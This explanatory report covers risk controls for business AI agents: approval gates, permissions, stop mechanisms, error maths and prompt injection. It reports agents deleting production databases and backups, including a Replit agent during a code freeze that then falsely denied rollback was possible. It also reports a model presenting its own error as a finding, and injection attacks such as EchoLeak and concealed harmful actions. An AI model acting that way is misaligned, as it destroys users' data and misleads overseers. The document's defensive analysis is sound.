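Singapore's guidance calls for approval at significant checkpoints, especially for high-stakes or irreversible actions, according to Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI*. LatticeFlow, which has turned the guidance into a list of controls, lists deletion, external communications and payments as examples of irreversible actions. Applied strictly, these examples would require approval even for paying a £30 invoice or sending a thank-you email. NIST warns that people who get too many requests learn to click "allow" without reading, so a company has to exempt some small actions.

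Some companies use a second model to approve or block an agent's actions. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe one they built for the coding tool Cursor. Before certain actions run, this small model compares them with the user's request, and it can open files to see what a command would do. If it blocks an action, it returns an explanation to the agent, which often finds a safer way to continue without involving the user.

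Auto-review blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Previously, roughly 40% of actions were blocked at some business customers. These figures have different bases, because most actions never reach the reviewing model and one chat can contain many actions. They also measure only how often work is interrupted. A system that approved every action would have a block rate of zero, so the important figure is the share of dangerous actions that Auto-review lets through, which Gomes and McPeak do not give.

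They tested for such failures on a set that included 6,122 labelled examples from about 12 hours of the company's own work, plus invented cases in which an agent read secrets or touched live data. They also ran the same case repeatedly to look for inconsistent answers, such as six approvals and four blocks. A fixed rule about payments above £500 gives the same answer every time, but it can't check whether a command suits the user's request. A fixed rule is the better first barrier for payments, because the amount is a good guide to the possible loss.

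### Execution and the log

Once the clerk approves, the payment software sends the order to the bank. If a brief network fault causes the bank's reply to be lost, the agent may treat the payment as failed and send it again, which could cost the company another £12,000. Payment systems commonly prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference, so that the bank can recognise the second request as a duplicate.

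The log entry should record which agent made the request, on whose behalf and with what values, who approved it, and how the bank responded. Booth and colleagues want each action linked to the agent's own identity, and ask how a company can make the record tamper-proof and trace it back to a person's authorisation. In Bradshaw's scenario, the evidence consists of chat records, tool logs and fragments of instructions, none of which gives a clear account on its own.

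The payment software should write this entry. A model can also explain why it paid, which may help an investigator, but the explanation is more text from the same model and may be wrong. If the agent reports that it paid £12,000 and the bank's record shows £12,400, the company needs to rely on the bank's record.

### Permissions for the supplier invoice

One restriction rarely suits a whole process. The manufacturer could set a different permission for each action on an invoice, as in this example.

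| Action | Agent's access | Limits | Who allows each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Read-only | Supplier invoices, with no access to payroll | Nobody, once the company has granted access |
| Match it to the order | Read-only, plus a draft report | Cannot edit the order or delivery record | Nobody, once the company has granted access |
| Change bank details | None, but may draft a request | The draft cannot alter the supplier's record | An employee, after calling the supplier on a known number |
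| Release payment | Write access through a narrow tool | Order price × quantity delivered, to the account on file | A fixed rule up to £500 each and £5,000 a day; the clerk above that |

The strictest permission applies to changing a supplier's bank details. The change itself moves no money, but a wrong account number redirects every later payment to that supplier, not just the payment for one invoice. The payment tool also takes the account number from the supplier's record, so restricting whom the tool can pay gives little protection if the same agent can edit that record. In Bradshaw's example, the agent changed bank details while correcting data, and the finance system approved the change automatically.

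The request to change bank details is held as a draft until it is released. This protects the company only if the agent's account lacks permission to release it. Otherwise, the agent can release the request itself.

The agent's access should also depend on whom it is working for. Suppose it serves the whole finance department and can therefore read both invoices and payroll, while the clerk may read only invoices. When the clerk asks a question, the system should allow only what both may do:

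permitted actions = agent's permissions ∩ user's permissions

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between the two, which here is reading invoices. LatticeFlow's list includes a control of this kind, which requires that an agent's permissions never exceed those of the person who authorised it. Without such a control, the clerk could learn salaries by asking the agent. Booth and colleagues raise a harder case, in which an answer combines many pieces of data. The clerk may be allowed to see every invoice but not a table of the company's margins that the agent has calculated from them.

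An agent should never have more access than its user, and it may need far less. A finance director may be able to open every account, but an agent that books the director's travel needs access to almost none of them. NIST raises a similar concern about agents that run on an employee's computer under the employee's own account, because they can impersonate the employee and have all of the employee's access. When an agent runs overnight with no user present, the company must name someone whose authority it works under and then set limits much tighter than that person's.

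Before the agent handles real invoices, the company can run it in an isolated test environment, or sandbox, with copied invoices and a pretend bank. IMDA advises companies to test the restrictions before deployment by attempting forbidden actions. For example, the manufacturer could have the test agent request a £600 payment without approval and confirm that the software blocks it. The test environment must have no working credentials for the real bank, or the agent could make a real payment during a test.

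### Treating models as powerful insiders

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, makes a general case for such controls in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026). He writes that engineers could trace the behaviour of traditional software to a particular piece of code, but nobody can do this with today's models. Companies still give these models sensitive data and let them take important actions. He proposes that companies treat a model as they already treat a powerful employee or contractor, because any capable insider can make mistakes or be compromised, even without malicious intent.

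Nadella concludes that the controls on what a model can access and do must be outside the model. He traces this to a security principle from the 1970s, that a program must not be able to bypass or alter the mechanism that enforces its permissions. In the invoice system, the payment software would enforce the £500 limit, and the agent would have no permission to change it. He also wants every meaningful action to leave tamper-proof evidence that a person can read, so that a company can reconstruct how an outcome came about without relying on the model's own explanation.

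Nadella thinks models can and should test each other, but he is wary of relying on one model to watch another because a company may end up with one system it cannot inspect supervising another. The concern applies to gates like Auto-review, where the reviewing model can misunderstand a command just as the agent did. Nadella recommends using different models for important outcomes. This makes a shared mistake less likely, though two models that read the same misleading invoice could still both get it wrong.

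Comparing agents with insiders is most useful for deciding how to separate duties. To limit the harm one dishonest or careless person can do, many companies do not let the employee who adds a supplier also pay that supplier. Under the same rule, an account that can change a supplier's bank details would not be able to make payments, whether a person or an agent uses it.

In other respects, an agent is unlike an employee. A company can run 50 copies of it at once, and all of them may make the same mistake. An employee who gets a strange instruction might wait and ask a manager, while an agent may carry on unless the system stops it. These differences are reasons to limit an agent more tightly than an employee. But an agent that must stop at every unusual invoice leaves most of the difficult work to the clerk. Microsoft also sells security software and would benefit if companies accepted the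 argument, but the argument does not depend on buying its products.

### Stopping a task midway

Nadella compares containment to an emergency brake and says an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task. Sending the agent a message telling it to stop is the weakest method, because it depends on the model complying. The company's software can instead refuse all further tool calls and cancel the agent's credentials. The cancellation may not take effect at once, because some systems accept a token until it expires without checking whether anyone has cancelled it. A ten-minute token could therefore keep working for up to ten minutes. Payments the agent has already scheduled may also go out unless someone cancels them separately.

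A stop button is useful only if someone notices the problem in time. An agent that makes one payment every five seconds will make 240 in the 20 minutes a clerk might take to notice that something is wrong. IMDA warns that agents' speed makes it hard to detect and prevent unauthorised actions before they cause harm. Holding payments in a queue until late afternoon would give the clerk several hours, but suppliers would get their money slightly later. Spending limits also help because they work even if nobody is watching.

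Stopping an agent can also leave a task half done. If the company stops it just after the payment, the ledger still shows the invoice as unpaid, and another agent or the clerk could pay it again. Someone therefore has to compare the ledger with the bank's records before work resumes.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, adds a further step between stopping an agent and restarting it. Its ten practices include collecting evidence, shutting down undesired activity, and verifying and strengthening containment before the agent resumes. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but it may also apply to companies that deploy them. It concerns agents that take significant actions nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. A payment of the wrong amount within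 the agent's limits would probably fall outside that definition, but the order of the steps still makes sense, because if the manufacturer restarts the agent before finding out why it overpaid, the agent may overpay again.

### Technical and practical reversal

Undoing an agent's action can mean returning a record to its earlier state (technical reversal) or putting right what the action did to people and money (practical reversal). Restoring a database from a backup achieves technical reversal but can make practical reversal harder. Suppose an agent pays a supplier's £12,000 invoice at 3 a.m. and then damages part of the ledger, and the company restores the copy from 2 a.m. The restored ledger shows the invoice as unpaid, although the money has left the bank, and it lacks every correct entry made since 2 a.m. For a single wrong entry, accountants usually add a correcting entry and leave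 the original visible, so that the ledger matches what happened.

A payment is often technically hard to reverse, but whether the company can recover the money depends on who received it. If the agent pays the packaging supplier £12,400 instead of £12,000, the supplier can deduct £400 from its next invoice. If the agent sends £12,000 to a stranger, the bank may be unable to recover it without the stranger's cooperation.

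Messages are even harder to undo. The company can delete its own copy of an email, and can sometimes recall one that nobody has opened, but it cannot take back information a supplier has already read. A second email can correct a wrong payment date but cannot undo the disclosure of another supplier's prices. A ten-minute delay before sending would let someone cancel an obvious mistake, but only if they checked the email during that time.

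Many changes are reversible only for a limited time. Correcting a wrong bank account number, for example, fully fixes the mistake only if it happens before the next payment run. IMDA adds that a change may be hard to reverse if it leads to obligations such as a contract or a sale. A company therefore needs to know whether it can undo an action and how soon it would discover a mistake.

Dayos, the Singapore company that replaced its help-desk software with an agent, lets the agent handle the simplest requests without an engineer's approval. Dayos argues that mistakes in these requests do no lasting damage because every action is reversible. The agent records its reasoning and a confidence score for each request, and a reviewer audits a selection biweekly. This is reasonable for most password resets, but a biweekly audit would be a poor safeguard for payments, since the recipient of a wrong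 payment could spend the money before the audit.

### Backups and the agent's own credentials

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent cannot damage it. NIST warns that agents with broad access may delete entire datasets or codebases while pursuing a goal. If an agent's account can delete both a ledger and its backups, one mistaken clean-up command may remove them all, and anyone who obtains the agent's key may do the same.

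Backups are safer when the agent's credentials can't reach them. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an agent wipes the ledger in one year out of 100, and separate backups turn out to be unusable one time in 100. The company then loses both about once in 10,000 years. If the agent's credentials also reach the backups, and half of the mistakes that wipe the ledger wipe the backups too, the company loses both about once in 200 years, or 50 times as often. Three more copies under the same credentials would barely help, because the same command could delete all of them.

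A second copy that updates continuously repeats a deletion within seconds, so the company needs older copies, in storage that a different account controls and that prevents deletion for a fixed period. The agent that updates the ledger needs no access to that storage. Staff should practise restoring from it, partly to find out how long a restoration takes and how many recent entries they would have to re-enter by hand.

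## How an agent's mistakes turn into losses

When an agent that acts alone misreads an invoice, nobody checks the payment before it goes out. The agent may then repeat the mistake or base later actions on it before anyone notices.

An agent can act so fast that people have little time to intervene. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* describes an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second. Nobody could judge individual deletions at that rate, so a check would have been needed before the first one.

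Losses grow when an agent repeats a mistake. Suppose a supplier changes the layout of its invoices, and an agent starts reading the total before discount as the amount due. It may overpay every invoice in the new layout, because later invoices give it no more reason to read the layout correctly than the first did. A clerk could make the same mistake, but would have a chance to notice it each time they typed in a payment.

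An agent can also cause a loss by getting an early step wrong, even if it carries out every later step correctly. Suppose it matches the packaging supplier's £12,400 invoice to an old order at £5.50 a box. It then calculates £11,000, pays that amount and tells the supplier that the other £1,400 is an overcharge. The arithmetic is right, so a check that compared the payment with the order the agent chose would not catch the mistake.

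*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their token budget, the amount of text they could process or produce, too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A person reading the report could still catch the mistake. If an agent had used the finding to replace the model behind a company's customer service, the mistake might have affected customers before anyone caught it.

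### The chance that a long task succeeds

A task with many steps can fail often even if each step is very reliable. Let q be the chance that one step succeeds. If steps succeed or fail independently, two steps both succeed with probability q × q, and n steps all succeed with probability:

chance of success = q^n

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time, but a 50-step task only about 61% of the time. To complete 95% of 50-step tasks, it could make only about one error in 1,000 steps, instead of one in 100. This helps explain why most of the developers in Pan and colleagues' 2025 survey limited their agents to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened.

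An agent can also catch some of its own errors, for example by running a test or reading a record again after changing it. If it catches and corrects a share s of them, the chance of an uncorrected error at each step falls to (1 − q) × (1 − s), and the formula becomes:

chance of success = [1 − (1 − q) × (1 − s)]^n

If the agent catches and corrects 80% of its errors, the chance of an uncorrected error falls from 1% to 0.2% per step, and a 50-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. The agent can therefore take five times as many steps with the same chance of success. If an action is irreversible, though, the agent must catch the error before acting.

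Both formulas assume that errors at different steps are independent, but in practice they are often not. A badly scanned contract, for example, can cause errors at ten steps. When errors cluster like this, fewer tasks fail for a given average error rate, but the failures are worse. As an extreme case, suppose an agent misunderstands 1% of its tasks and gets every step of those wrong, but makes no errors in the rest. Its average success rate per step is still 99%. It completes 99% of 50-step tasks, instead of the 61% expected if errors were independent, but each failed task contains 50 errors.

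Self-checking also works less well when the cause of the original error affects the check too. An agent that misread an invoice's layout will probably misread it again when checking, though it may easily spot a mistyped digit. If a company measured the 80% detection rate on typing errors, but the agent catches only 20% of its errors in live work because most are misunderstandings, the 50-step success rate falls from 90% to about 67%.

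The formulas also count any uncorrected error as a failed task, which is too strict for something like an awkward sentence in an internal note. They count only whether a task fails, so a rejected payment order is treated the same as a deleted ledger.

### How reliable current agents are

Tests of AI agents usually score whole tasks, so their results are closer to q^n than to q. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer. If each task took 50 independent steps, that score would imply a success rate of about 99.4% per step. Someone watching a few steps could think the agent almost faultless, even though it fails more than a quarter of its tasks.

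GPT-6 Astra was also faster, taking about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations. The older GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. If both ran continuously for 24 hours, GPT-6 Astra would attempt 36 tasks and fail about 10, while GPT-5.6 Sol would attempt 19 and fail between six and seven. GPT-6 Astra would therefore fail a smaller share of its tasks but more tasks in total. A company that uses the extra speed to do more work needs to watch the number of errors as well as the error rate.

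Coding results have also improved quickly. *Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1* (Sobel, 2026) compares two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable on 26 difficult coding tasks. The share of attempts that succeeded first time rose from 53% to 71%, and failures partway through a run nearly disappeared. The test comes from Snorkel AI, which sells data and test environments to AI developers. With only 26 tasks, a different set could have given a noticeably larger or smaller gain.

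Fewer interrupted runs should mean fewer half-finished tasks to clean up. But the newer model still failed on 29% of attempts, and most of those runs presumably finished with a wrong result. A wrong result that looks complete is harder to notice than an interrupted run, so it may go straight into use.

In the October 2026 round of Epoch AI's tests of models on its own staff's work, six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

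Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it, so meeting 65% of the criteria does not mean completing 65% of the tasks. A drafting system that meets 65% of the criteria could be useful, since an employee can fix the rest. But an agent that publishes its work without review should be judged by how often the work needs no correction.

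The selection of tasks also made the models look worse. Epoch had removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. A test that drops tasks once models can do them will keep showing failures even as models become able to do more kinds of work.

Epoch published another round in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), in which none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A company choosing between them by general benchmark scores could therefore have missed a 17-point difference on this kind of work. Two Claude models did meet the standard Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

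The models in the November test relied heavily on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. These tendencies make it doubtful that an agent would catch 80% of its own errors on research tasks. An agent that matches invoices may do much better, because it can compare its answer with an order and a delivery record.

Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks requiring judgement. That is encouraging for invoice processing, most of which has a right answer. But a clearly defined test can leave out the difficult part of a job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three tests of professional work and concluded that the tasks were too self-contained for high scores to imply that the work could be fully automated. For example,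 a test that supplied the packaging invoice, the order and the delivery record would leave out the telephone call in which the purchasing manager agreed to a higher price.

### The expected cost of errors

The simple formula for expected loss, which multiplies the number of actions by the chance and the cost of an error, leaves out any checks and does not separate errors that can be reversed from those that cannot. With both included, the average loss over a batch of cases is:

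expected loss = N × e × (1 − d) × [(1 − u) × r + u × c]

N is the number of cases, and e is the share with an error. The detection rate, d, is the share of errors that a check catches before they take effect. Of the errors that take effect, a share u is irreversible. Reversing an error costs r, and an irreversible error costs c. The first three terms give the number of errors that take effect, and the expression in square brackets is their average cost.

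Suppose a US company's agent processes 10,000 invoices and gets 100 of them (1%) wrong. Reversing an error costs $50, and an irreversible error costs $2,000. Automated checks catch 60% of errors at negligible cost. The company could instead have a person review every invoice, which would catch 70% of errors. At two minutes per invoice and $20 an hour, the review would cost $6,667. All these inputs are illustrative.

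| Share of errors that are irreversible | Loss with automated checks | Loss with human review | Reduction in losses | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $21,500 | $16,125 | $5,375 | $6,667 |
| 50% | $41,000 | $30,750 | $10,250 | $6,667 |

Automated checks let 40 errors through and human review lets 30 through, so human review prevents ten more. If a quarter of errors are irreversible, the average error costs $537.50, and preventing ten saves less than the review costs. If half are irreversible, the average error costs $1,025, and preventing ten saves more than the review costs. The two options cost the same when about 32% of errors are irreversible.

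The company could review only the invoices payable to recipients who would not return a wrong payment. Suppose these make up 25% of invoices, staff can identify them in advance, and errors are as common among them as among the rest. Reviewing them would cost $1,667 and save $5,000, while reviewing the other 75% would cost $5,000 and save only $375. Human review of the riskiest payments is therefore worthwhile, even though reviewing every invoice is not.

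The result also depends on whether people and automated checks catch the same errors. If a reviewer worked after the automated checks and caught 70% of the errors they had missed, only 12 of the original 100 would get through. Losses would fall from $21,500 to $6,450 in the 25% case, a saving that easily covers the cost of reviewing every invoice. If the reviewer mostly found errors that the software had already caught, the benefit could be close to zero. Each check's detection rate on its own is not enough to determine the benefit of using both, and the share of errors people catch varies widely with the conditions they work under.

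Better models make review less worthwhile if nothing else changes. If the error rate halves to 0.5%, review saves only $5,125 even when half of the errors are irreversible, which is less than it costs. But companies may also let a better model handle larger payments. If the cost of an irreversible error doubled at the same time, review would save $10,125, which is again more than it costs.

An average can also hide the risk of a disaster. Suppose the agent makes no errors in 99 batches out of 100, then misreads a new invoice format and gets every payment in the remaining batch wrong. Its average error rate is still 1%. If the checks still catch 60% of errors and a quarter are irreversible, the expected loss per batch is still $21,500, but the bad batch would cost $2.15 million. A company that could easily absorb $21,500 on every batch might not survive a loss of that size, which is a reason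 to cap an agent's total payments even if the average loss makes a cap look unnecessary.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, was using a platform from the software company Replit to build an app by describing what he wanted in plain language. By SaaStr's account, the agent had direct access to the app's live database. SaaStr had not realised that the preview and development versions used the same database.

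After some queries came back empty, Replit's agent ran commands that destroyed 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. It did this during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing, and despite eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr concluded that Replit's system had no way to enforce a freeze. The warnings were only text for the model to follow, and it still had permission to delete data.

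The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the app back to an earlier state. This was false, and he recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025). The Stack notes that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. The false answer did not change any records, but if Lemkin had believed it and given up, a recoverable loss would have become permanent. False information can therefore increase the loss from an earlier action.

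When Lemkin questioned the agent, it produced the explanation that it had "panicked", which several accounts of the incident repeat. This is weak evidence about the cause, since the same model had just produced false information about the recovery options. The evidence for the shared database and the agent's access to it is much stronger, because SaaStr and Replit agree on both.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. NDTV reports that he offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. The company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically and restricted the agent to the development version by default. With that separation, the same commands would have destroyed only test data. Replit also added a planning mode in which users can discuss an app with the agent without letting it change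 anything, so in that mode the agent is in effect an insight-only system. SaaStr welcomed both changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It had a separate test environment, but on 24 April 2026 a coding agent from the software company Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted its production database with one request to PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the same request also deleted all the backups of the storage volume, and that the deletion took nine seconds.

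According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. But it used a root API token, a key with very broad access, which also worked on the live system. PocketOS therefore already had something like the separation between test and live systems that Replit introduced after the SaaStr deletion, but the token let the agent bypass it.

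The data was lost because one request could destroy both the database and its backups, and nothing stopped the request from running. The agent's speed probably made little difference, although the nine seconds attracted much of the attention. An employee who sent the same request with the same key would have deleted the database just as fast.

PocketOS eventually got its data back, according to both Crane and Railway, but Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the disruption lasted 30 hours. Crane wrote that some customers could not run their businesses without PocketOS, so some of the losses probably fell on rental companies that had never chosen to use the agent.

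Crane blamed Cursor's agent, Railway's system and an AI industry that, in his view, advertises safety faster than it delivers it. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* quotes his phrase "systemic failures" and says the agent had production-level access. Crane had an interest in directing customers' anger at his suppliers. But his basic point is sound, because the loss required a wrong request from the agent, a key with too much access, and backups that the same key could reach. Removing any one of the three would have prevented the loss or made it much smaller.

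### The dispute over Amazon's outage

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about whether an AI agent caused an outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes, The Decoder reports. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers used was down for 13 hours. The newspaper attributed at least two outages to Amazon's AI tools.

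Amazon confirmed to Reuters in February 2026 that an outage had affected a service that helps customers track their spending. In its published reply, Amazon blamed user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access permissions. It said the outage affected only that service, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. The damage was therefore probably small, even if the service was down for 13 hours.

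The two accounts of the cause are compatible. Kiro chose to delete the environment rather than repair it, and its role was broad enough that the software allowed the deletion. Either a narrower role or a decision to repair the environment would have prevented the harm that day.

Amazon argues that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. That is true, but an agent may still have made the outage more likely. Suppose an engineer with too much access makes a destructive choice in one task out of 10,000, while an agent with the same access does so in one out of 1,000. Either could cause the outage, but the same configuration error would be ten times as dangerous with the agent. To find out, Amazon would need to compare how often people and agents make such choices on similar work.

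Amazon also said that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action, and that users configure which actions it can take, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. If the newspaper's account is right, someone must have either approved the deletion or changed the settings so that it needed no approval. Amazon sells Kiro and benefits if customers blame the configuration, while the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. GeekWire notes that many outlets picked up the story as one that raises the question of who, or what, is responsible when an agent's work goes wrong.

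### How often such losses occur

These incidents show how losses arise, but they are a poor guide to how often losses occur. Deleted databases make news, and the SaaStr and PocketOS incidents became well known because the companies' founders wrote about them publicly. A company whose agent overpays suppliers by £400 a few times a month may never notice, and has no reason to publicise the error if it does. Permanent losses may also be underreported, since a founder may find it easier to tell the story once the data are back. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an apparent exception, the loss of months of work after an agent received access to a production server.

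*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells tools for controlling agents, so it benefits if the problem seems common. The count also can't be converted into a failure rate, because the number of agents in use is unknown. 188 failures would be nearly one in ten of 2,000 deployments, but about one in 10,000 of two million. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Claude models breaking into real outside systems, but this happened during cybersecurity tests, not ordinary company deployments.

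A company can get a better estimate by auditing a random sample of its own agent's proposed payments, before any check has removed the errors. If it examines 500 and finds five wrong, its best estimate is a 1% error rate, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.3% to 2.3%. In the invoice example, where a quarter of errors are irreversible, reviewing every payment becomes worthwhile at an error rate of about 1.24%, which falls within that range, so an audit of 500 payments would be too small to settle whether the review is worthwhile.

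## How outsiders can misuse an agent's authority

An outsider can make an agent cause a loss without breaking into the company's systems, by writing something the agent will read. For example, the packaging supplier could hide a sentence in its £12,400 invoice telling any AI system to accept the higher price. The accounts clerk would never see the sentence, but the agent might follow it. Making an AI system follow an outsider's instructions by putting them in material it reads is called prompt injection.

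### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

A language model receives the company's instructions, the clerk's question and the supplier's invoice as one sequence of text, and predicts what comes next. Nothing in that process reliably marks the company's words as commands and the supplier's as information.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack. In SQL injection, someone enters a database command in a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command separately from the form entry, so that the database never treats the entry as a command. Current models have no equivalent separation, and David C thinks developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection.

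Developers can make these attacks less likely to succeed. Some train models to prioritize the company's instructions, and others mark outside text as data or filter out suspicious passages. David C is wary of filters that block known phrases because an attacker can keep rewording the same request. He advises companies to plan for a successful attack and to assume that the attacker could do anything an outsider with direct access to the agent's tools could do.

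A tool that pays any amount to any account is very dangerous if an outsider can manipulate the agent using it. A tool that accepts only an order number gives the outsider much less to exploit. Attacks, unlike accidents, are not random. An agent that misreads an invoice may overpay by £400 or underpay by £1,000, but an attacker will aim for the largest payment the tools allow. The average cost of an agent's past mistakes is therefore a poor guide to what an attack would cost.

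### The confused deputy

Programs had this weakness long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, which translated code into a form the computer could run, had permission to write to its own directory so it could record usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging information, and when one of them named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it and the billing information was lost.

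The user relied on the compiler's authority to write to that file. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources and could not keep them separate. His solution was the capability, an object that identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. A user would have to supply a capability for the output file, and someone with no right to change the billing records would not have one for them.

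An agent that reads a supplier's invoice and can pay from the company's account can be misused as the compiler was, but the problem is harder to fix. Tymshare's programmers could identify which lines of code wrote the user's output and which wrote the statistics. A model's choice of tool call may depend on any text in its context, so other software can't reliably determine whose request the call serves. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable".

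One recommended rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading email from strangers would then have only the access the company would give a stranger.

Applied strictly, the rule would stop an agent from paying any invoice it had read. The manufacturer could get around this by having one model read the invoice and pass on only an order number, which ordinary software would check against the order and delivery records before paying. The supplier's text would never reach anything that could release money. At worst, it could cause the software to pay for the wrong genuine order, at the agreed price. However, the software could not use a legitimate explanation in the invoice, such as a reason for the higher price.

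### What an attacker gains at each grade

The same hidden sentence has different consequences depending on what the system may do.

| Grade | What the hidden sentence could achieve | What must happen before money is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Insight-only | A report that wrongly describes £12,400 as the agreed price | The clerk believes the report and pays |
| Drafting | A payment order for £12,400 | The clerk submits the order |
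| Acting after approval | A request to pay £12,400, perhaps with a misleading reason | The clerk approves it, or the gate fails |
| Acting alone | A payment of £12,400 | Nothing more, if the tools and limits allow it |

The first three grades depend on a person noticing the problem, so an attacker has a reason to hide it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that tested whether attackers could do so. The security company Gray Swan ran it with AI developers and with government AI institutes from the UK and US. In most scenarios, contestants had to make an agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final response. In one example, an agent asked to check for urgent emails marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary.

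Many attacks that caused the harmful action failed to hide it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final response met the concealment criteria in about 53% of those cases. Multiplying the two gives its published attack success rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5's final response met the criteria in only about 24% of such cases, so its published rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts.

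The published rates are therefore more relevant to systems whose work a person sees before it takes effect. If a drafting system's response reveals the attack, the clerk has a chance to stop it. An agent acting alone has already made the payment by the time its final response reveals the attack, so the higher figures are the better guide for such agents.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

A system with only read access can still do harm by disclosing data, even before anyone acts on its answers. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, showed that an outsider could cause such a disclosure. Copilot answers questions using an employee's emails and files, but it could not send email by itself.

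*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that researchers at Aim Security found in January 2025. An outsider sent an employee an email that looked like ordinary business. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with confidential material and follow the instructions in it. Its answer then caused the employee's software to send some of the confidential data to an outside server, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft had defences against suspicious instructions, outside links and unapproved websites, but the researchers got past all of them.

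Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the details became public in June, and customers did not have to do anything. No attacker is known to have used EchoLeak against a customer, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded its exploitation as "none", according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public vulnerability record. Reddy and Gujral still call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit because it worked on a product that companies were using.

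Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both scores measure how bad the flaw could have been, not how likely an attack was.

A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research when users connected it to their Gmail accounts. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the outgoing request came from the AI service itself, so a company monitoring its own computers could have missed it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no known campaign that used it against victims either. But if a customer's own logs cannot show such an attack, the lack of customer reports is only weak evidence that none happened, and the provider's logs are a better source.

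The Microsoft Security Response Center has since recorded another flaw in the same product, *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. Customers again did not have to take any action. Not all disclosure flaws involve prompt injection, so this one may not have.

### Private data, outside content and a way out

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats EchoLeak as a combination of three ordinary features. Copilot could read private company data, it could read content from outsiders, and its answers could trigger a request to an outside server. An outsider could use these features together because the model tended to follow instructions in retrieved text.

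This kind of theft requires all three features. A system without private data has nothing confidential to reveal, and an attacker has no way to give instructions to a system that reads no outside content. If the system has no outward channel, injected text could still distort an answer, but the data would stay inside the company.

The outward channel is the easiest to overlook. A web search sends information out as well as bringing it in, because the search terms and the address of a requested page go to someone else's server. An insight-only system that can search the web, read the company's files and open incoming email therefore has all three features, even though it cannot change any records.

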